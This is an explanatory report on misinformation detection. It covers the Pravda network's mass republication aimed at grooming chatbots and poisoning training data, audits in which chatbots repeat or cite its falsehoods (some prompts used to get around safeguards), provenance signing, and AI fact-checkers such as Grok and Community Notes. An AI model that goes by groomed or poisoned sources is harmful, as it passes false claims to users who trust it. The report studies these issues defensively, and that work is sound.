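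Detecting colluding outlets remains an unsolved problem. If two websites agree to publish the same lie and each writes its own article with its own details, neither article is a copy that can be removed. From the text alone, the websites look like two honest reporters who found the same thing. Metales and colleagues suggest looking at who owns the outlets, when they published, and whether they share errors, but they didn't test these signals.

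### The Pravda network

The best-known real case of mass republication is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that began in 2022. The sites are named like separate local or specialist outlets, but they mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 sites and cites an estimate of 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, and one of the English ones had about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concludes that the operators want to influence AI models rather than human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

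NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce disinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to false stories on the network's sites.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute that reading. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to four chatbots, in four separate sessions in each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. They argue that chatbots cite the network because of data voids, not because anyone has successfully groomed them.

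The two studies are closer on how often chatbots cite the network (12% and 8%) than on how often they repeat its claims (34% and 5%). Differences in method explain part of the larger gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts deliberately sought disinformation, and some of those included instructions for getting around the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful. But hostile prompts don't explain the whole gap. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the falsehood, although the app had never been available in Ukraine.

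The second study also has weaknesses. It used fewer chatbots, and its 416 answers are repeated responses to just 13 questions, so they provide much less independent information than answers to 416 different questions would. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary, but they published their materials, and they criticise NewsGuard for not releasing all its prompts.

Alyukov and colleagues favor data voids as the explanation mainly because all 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions. Of these answers, 14 came from questions taken from NewsGuard and 20 from questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories. If grooming had worked, they would expect links across all kinds of questions. However, mass republication should also have the most effect where there are few genuine reports. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how repeated disinformation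 can exploit data voids in this way. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out a campaign doing this on purpose, but they doubt that this one does, since it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. The operators' intention matters less to someone running a detector, who has to deal with a search that returns many copies of a false report and little else.

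### Newer audits

Three tests from 2026 had mixed results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January, though its ten claims were about news in general, not just the Pravda network.

NewsGuard reported in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) that Anthropic's chatbot Claude had become more vulnerable. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in response to 3 of 20 ordinary prompts and 2 of 10 hostile ones, citing three sites in the Pravda network and the Russian state broadcaster RT. In a similar audit a year earlier, it had given false information for 3 of 45 prompts. The increase from 3 in 45 to 5 in 30 could easily be chance, and the two audits tested different claims. The Pravda citations are a clearer change, because Claude had cited the network in support of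 a falsehood only twice in seven earlier audits.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots that the US broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July. They asked a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and used no hostile prompts. The chatbots refuted the claims about three-quarters of the time. Unlike the other audits, NPR's also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

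| Test | Chatbots | Answers | Hostile prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, published March 2025 | 10 | 450 | One third | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | Some questions taken from NewsGuard | 5% supported the claim |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026, pro-Kremlin claims | Claude only | 30 | One third | 17% repeated the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 180 | None | About 75% refuted the claim |

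These figures don't form a trend, because the claims, prompts and scoring rules all differ. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich. It found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. That finding is consistent with both sides of the dispute.

### Copies in training data

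All these audits measure chatbots' answers, and most of the chatbots could search the web. Copies might also affect a model through its training text, and blocking a website later would not undo that. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

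DFRLab's evidence doesn't fully support its claim that this will almost certainly skew future models. Developers filter the archive before using it, and the model in the test, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text collected before most of the Pravda articles existed. Results for two older cases were mixed. The model could complete an RT article about supposed biological weapons laboratories, which appeared in the archive at least 17 times, almost word for word. But it couldn't reproduce articles from a site in the Doppelganger campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

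### Treating a network as one source

Eleven Pravda sites spread one of the false claims in the 2026 audit of Claude, that 450 Ukrainians die each month trying to cross the Tisza river into Hungary. A detector should count those eleven sites as one source at most, but the copy-finding program might fail to match them because translations share almost no phrases with the original. Metales and colleagues tested only English articles. Names and numbers may survive translation, but no study here has tested whether they are enough to identify copies.

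Ownership is a better guide in this case. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to a single company in Crimea. A detector's operator can therefore put all the known sites in one chain, whatever their language or wording. NewsGuard counted about 150 sites in early 2025 and nearly 300 a year later, so the list needs regular updates. It also has to cover the network's social media accounts. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on the Russian platform VK instead. However, Alyukov and colleagues still found links to Pravda sites in Copilot's answers that April.

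## Deciding how far to rely on a detector

Even with copies grouped and known networks listed, a detector will miss some fabrications and flag some true posts. The harm from these mistakes depends on how the verdicts are used. A detector with known weaknesses can still help people decide what to check first. Letting it remove posts on its own is riskier. Letting it certify posts as true is riskiest, because a certificate makes a missed falsehood more believable than it would be without a detector.

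### The same error rates in three uses

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts a day, 2% of them false. Its detector catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, so it flags 180 false posts and 490 true ones. Only 27% of the 670 flagged posts are false, because true posts outnumber false ones by 49 to 1. The other 9,330 posts pass, and 20 of them are false.

Now suppose that deceivers rewrite their posts and the catch rate falls to 60%, while the false alarms stay the same. The detector then flags 120 false posts and passes 80. The table shows the effect on each use, assuming that reviewers have time for 200 flagged posts a day and pick them at random:

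| Use | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every flagged post | 180 false and 490 true posts removed | 120 false and 490 true posts removed |
| Review 200 flagged posts | About 54 false posts found | About 39 false posts found |
| Certify every post that passes | 20 false posts certified | 80 false posts certified |

Removing the flagged posts does more good than harm only if

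p × H > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the share of flagged posts that are false, H is the harm of leaving a false post up, and C is the harm of removing a true one. Before the rewriting, H has to be at least 2.7 times C, and afterwards 4.1 times. A platform might accept that for dangerous medical advice but not for celebrity gossip. If it wanted nine in ten removals to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 20 true posts a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% instead of 5%.

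The weakened detector is still much more useful for choosing which posts staff review. Staff who checked 200 random posts would find about four false ones, and with the detector they find roughly ten times as many in the same number of checks. A false alarm takes some of their time but doesn't silence anyone. The danger is that staff never see the false posts the detector misses. The number of flagged posts gives little warning of this, because it falls only from 670 to 610, which staff could easily mistake for a quiet day.

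Certification gives readers very little information because 98% of all posts are already true, compared with 99.8% of certified posts before the rewriting and 99.1% after it. It is far more useful to a deceiver, whose chance of getting a false post certified rises from 10% to 40% with the rewriting.

The figures change for posts that people already doubt. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to verify. Where Grok answered "true" or "false", it judged 51.4% of the posts true. If half of such posts are false and the detector's error rates stay the same, 95% of the posts it flags will be false, which makes removal easier to defend. But almost 10% of the posts it passes will also be false, rising to 30% after the rewriting.

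Refusing to certify anything also has a drawback, because people wrongly doubt true posts. Wack and Warren cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, which found that people were worse at recognising true news than false news. Fact-checkers seldom help with this, since verdicts of "true" or "mostly true" make up only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's. Leaving a post unlabelled can mislead as well. In one experiment, labelling some false headlines made people rate the unlabelled ones as more accurate. A platform can reasonably confirm a post when it has found a record that supports it, but not just because it found nothing suspicious in the post.

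### Evidence that the deceiver didn't write

A fact-checker can check the Eastmere story against the inspectors' register and look for the article on the newspaper's site. Photographs and videos are harder to check because there is usually no register of them. Signed provenance data, which record where a file came from, are an attempt to fill that gap.

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or program that follows the standard writes a manifest, a set of statements about how the file was made, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. It ties the manifest to the file with a code computed from the file's contents, then signs the result with a secret key. A certificate identifies the key's owner. Editing programs that support the standard can add their own signed entries.

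A validator, the program that checks a file, recomputes the code, tests the signature and looks for the signer on C2PA's list of trusted signers. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three results:

- "Trusted" means that the record is intact and the signer is on the list.
- "Valid" means that the record is intact, but the signer may not be on the list.
- "No Content Credentials found" means that nobody attached a record or that something stripped it out.

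A record can be valid and still come from a deceiver, because anyone with a signing key could have made it. A missing record is poor evidence of forgery, because using the standard is optional, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the data. If 5% of genuine photographs and no fake ones arrived with a record, a missing record would multiply the odds of a fake by only 1.05. An invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture can sometimes reconnect a file with its lost record, but C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or fake watermarks and that fingerprint matches are only probable.

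Adoption is growing from a low base. C2PA began certifying products in June 2025, and by mid-May 2026 it had certified 54 from 31 companies, while more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA has since announced that TikTok has joined its steering committee. In December 2026, Sony opened its verification service, previously for news organisations, to individual photographers, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. The service checks that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject, and it is meant to protect the provenance record when social media platforms strip it. Photographers need a subscription to the service and a licence, which costs $24.99 a year in the United States.

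Independent researchers are much less confident in the standard than its promoters. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the specifications and tested widely used validators. They found that attackers could replace timestamps without detection, and that someone could change the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating the signature. A photographer had shown that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but one certified validator still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid. An image from an Arizona state pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

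C2PA says its certification is an independent signal that a product meets minimum security requirements. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves. They recommend against using the system for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures yet. A reviewer can still use a trusted record as one piece of evidence, but these findings are a strong reason not to let it trigger a certificate automatically.

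Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for attaching their data after capture, which leaves every later step open to compromise. An optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro instead signs the data at the camera's sensor, and Apple's servers turn the signed data into a reference picture that nobody can alter. Viewers can compare this with the published version. Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026) reports that the feature wasn't available in China at launch and that phones in the EU can't take such pictures. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes developers' objection that someone could photograph a screen showing a fake image, which the sensor would record accurately.

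### Genuine photographs with false captions

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of the locked gates of Eastmere's treatment plant during the March maintenance, and the camera signs it. A deceiver then posts it with the false caption "Closed after inspectors found lead". The picture passes every check because it is real, unaltered and from the right place and date. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that validated provenance doesn't prove that content is true, and that trust in it depends on trust in the signer. An honest signer doesn't help here, because the photographer never vouched for the caption.

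People who make fake news may usually choose real pictures. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a competition at Penn State University in which 110 people used language models to write fake news stories (*Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*). Of the 63 stories with pictures, 51 used authentic ones and 12 used AI-generated ones, so a perfect detector of AI images would have flagged only about a fifth of them. The entrants were university students and staff, and the proportion may differ among professional deceivers. However, Digital Journal also reported that footage from other conflicts recirculated during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

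To catch a false caption, a fact-checker has to find the picture's earlier uses and compare the caption with what people said about the picture then. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe a strict version of this check in an AI system that drafts corrections on X. If a draft says that a picture is out of context, the cited source must contain exactly the same picture. This works for recycled images but wouldn't help with the Eastmere photograph if the deceiver were the first to publish it. The fact-checker would then have to check the caption separately against the inspectors' register.

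Provenance data are better suited to defending real pictures than to exposing false stories. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that he and colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS began building provenance tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. An honest photographer can use a signed original to answer that accusation.

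### People as the fallback

Sending doubtful items to people helps only if they can do something the detector can't. In the second half of the Penn State competition, 84 new participants each read nine fake and nine real stories and had to tell them apart without using the internet. They identified about 60% of the fake stories, as did GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. On the real stories, GPT-4o was 68% more effective than the participants. Wang and colleagues think the model benefited from training on recent news. They also suspect that people called too many stories fake because they knew some were.

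That test is from 2024, and current models would probably score differently. But the tendency to reject true news fits the newer meta-analysis, and professional reviewers are also warned about each item, since they see it because a detector flagged it.

If reviewers in the workload example read all 670 flagged posts without outside sources and judge 60% of both the true and the false ones correctly, they will remove 108 false posts and 196 true ones, so most of their removals will be mistakes. If access to records raises their accuracy to 90%, they will remove 162 false posts and 49 true ones. Reviewers therefore need time and sources more than they need experience at spotting fakes.

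Even professionals with those advantages often disagree. Wack and Warren cite newer results from Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, who hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts from X. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. A platform should therefore get a second opinion before removing a disputed post. Anyone who measures a detector against a single reviewer is also partly measuring that reviewer's judgement.

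### Assistants already in public use

Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests, such as "is this true?", to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. An earlier version of their study, *@Grok Is This True?*, compared both assistants with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In the newer comparison of 188 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (59.3%).

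Grok was not necessarily wrong about 42% of the posts, because some of the disagreement was probably one of degree. This was also true of disagreements between the two assistants. They gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both judged, gave opposite verdicts on 13.6%, and differed more mildly on the remaining third or so. The agreement figures also don't include the catch rate and false-alarm rate needed for the workload example.

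Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of those that contained phrases such as "is this true". They asked Perplexity to judge 600 of the cases, but didn't check the answers against the facts. Where Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% offered no evidence. Readers can't check answers without a source or link, so such answers are a weak basis for certifying anything.

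Agreement between assistants is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they can repeat the same falsehood. During the Israel-Iran war in June 2025, a rumour spread that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. NewsGuard found that both Grok and Perplexity wrongly confirmed it, according to Digital Journal. Grok also said an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv appeared real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents Grok's incorrect answers from the first days of the war, when an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport reached 6.8 million views. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, advises against trusting Grok on a single fast-moving story, though it says Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts.

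X's other system, Community Notes, lets volunteers attach corrections to posts. A note appears publicly only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. AI programs have been able to propose notes since September 2025, but people still decide which ones appear.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same set of posts. Raters across the political spectrum marked the AI notes as helpful more often, but only 13% of the AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 18% of the human ones. This may be because the AI could start only after enough users had flagged a post, and later notes collect fewer ratings. Among raters who had read every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

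Li and Bakker didn't check whether the notes were correct, and raters can find an inaccurate note helpful. The closest measure of accuracy is a tag that dissatisfied raters could add to mark a note as incorrect. On posts with both AI and human notes, an average of 24.0% of these raters tagged the AI notes as incorrect and 22.6% tagged the human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They called the AI notes unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%), frequently because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

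By June 2026, X's own AI writer was producing 52% of the notes that appeared publicly, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on the system. They give no accuracy figure for it either. Their account is more useful as an example of a system that publishes no note on most posts. The largest stream that month contained 682,889 posts. The AI writer drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes for 8,981, and 946 of those posts ended up with a public note. X also ties each AI writer's daily limit to its recent ratings, so a program that starts to perform badly loses most of its reach even if no one notices the decline. A writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one that reaches 20% may submit 500.

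This caution results in low coverage. Of the 29,294 questioned posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 84% had no note and only 3.3% had a public one. The safeguard also depends on volunteers continuing to rate notes. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimate in a working paper, described by Indicator, that ratings, contributors and new notes all declined relative to the earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch. If people ask Grok instead of writing and rating notes, the human check on AI-written notes will weaken as those notes make up a larger share of the total.

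None of these evaluations included posts rewritten to fool the assistants. Their results describe ordinary use, and a determined deceiver would probably fool the assistants more often.

### Working rules

An operator can turn these findings into a few rules, although the exact cut-offs depend on what a mistake would cost.

The system should withhold a verdict when its evidence doesn't settle the claim. This includes claims too vague to check, claims supported only by a chain of copies, and claims about events so recent that the relevant record may not exist yet. Missing provenance data should never be the sole reason to call a picture fake. Li and Bakker's writer produced no note for 6.9% of the posts it received because it had too little evidence. An operator should publish the share of cases in which the system withholds a verdict beside the error rate, since a system can avoid nearly all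 errors by hardly ever answering.

A person should decide whether the platform removes or certifies a post, unless delay would cause severe harm and the removal is easy to reverse. People should also handle cases where credible sources contradict each other, and claims that could affect an election or a share price. The reviewer should check the sources before reading the detector's explanation, which can be persuasive even when it is wrong. If the operator records both the reviewer's and the detector's judgements, it can find out later which was wrong. Wei and colleagues list auditable, human-in-the-loop systems of this kind among the field's open challenges.

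Retesting needs a fixed schedule as well as triggers, because a fall in the catch rate is slow to show in live traffic. In the workload example, a random sample of 500 posts the detector passed would contain about one false post before the rewriting and four after it. Reviewers who wrongly rejected even 1% of the true posts would add about five mistakes, enough to hide the difference. A private set of 100 altered false posts shows the same change at once, because the number caught drops from about 90 to about 60. Such a set covers only known kinds of alteration, so each confirmed miss should go into it.

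The operator should also run the test again when

- a supplier changes the model, or the operator changes its instructions, its search collection or its list of publishers,
- the number of flagged posts or the typical score shifts without a known cause,
- reviewers confirm a serious miss, or more authors win appeals against removal,
- one account submits many near-copies of the same text, or
- the platform adds a language or subject, or a war or election begins.

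If the detector fails a retest, the operator should stop certification first and automatic removal next. Review can usually continue, as long as reviewers also check some posts the detector didn't flag.
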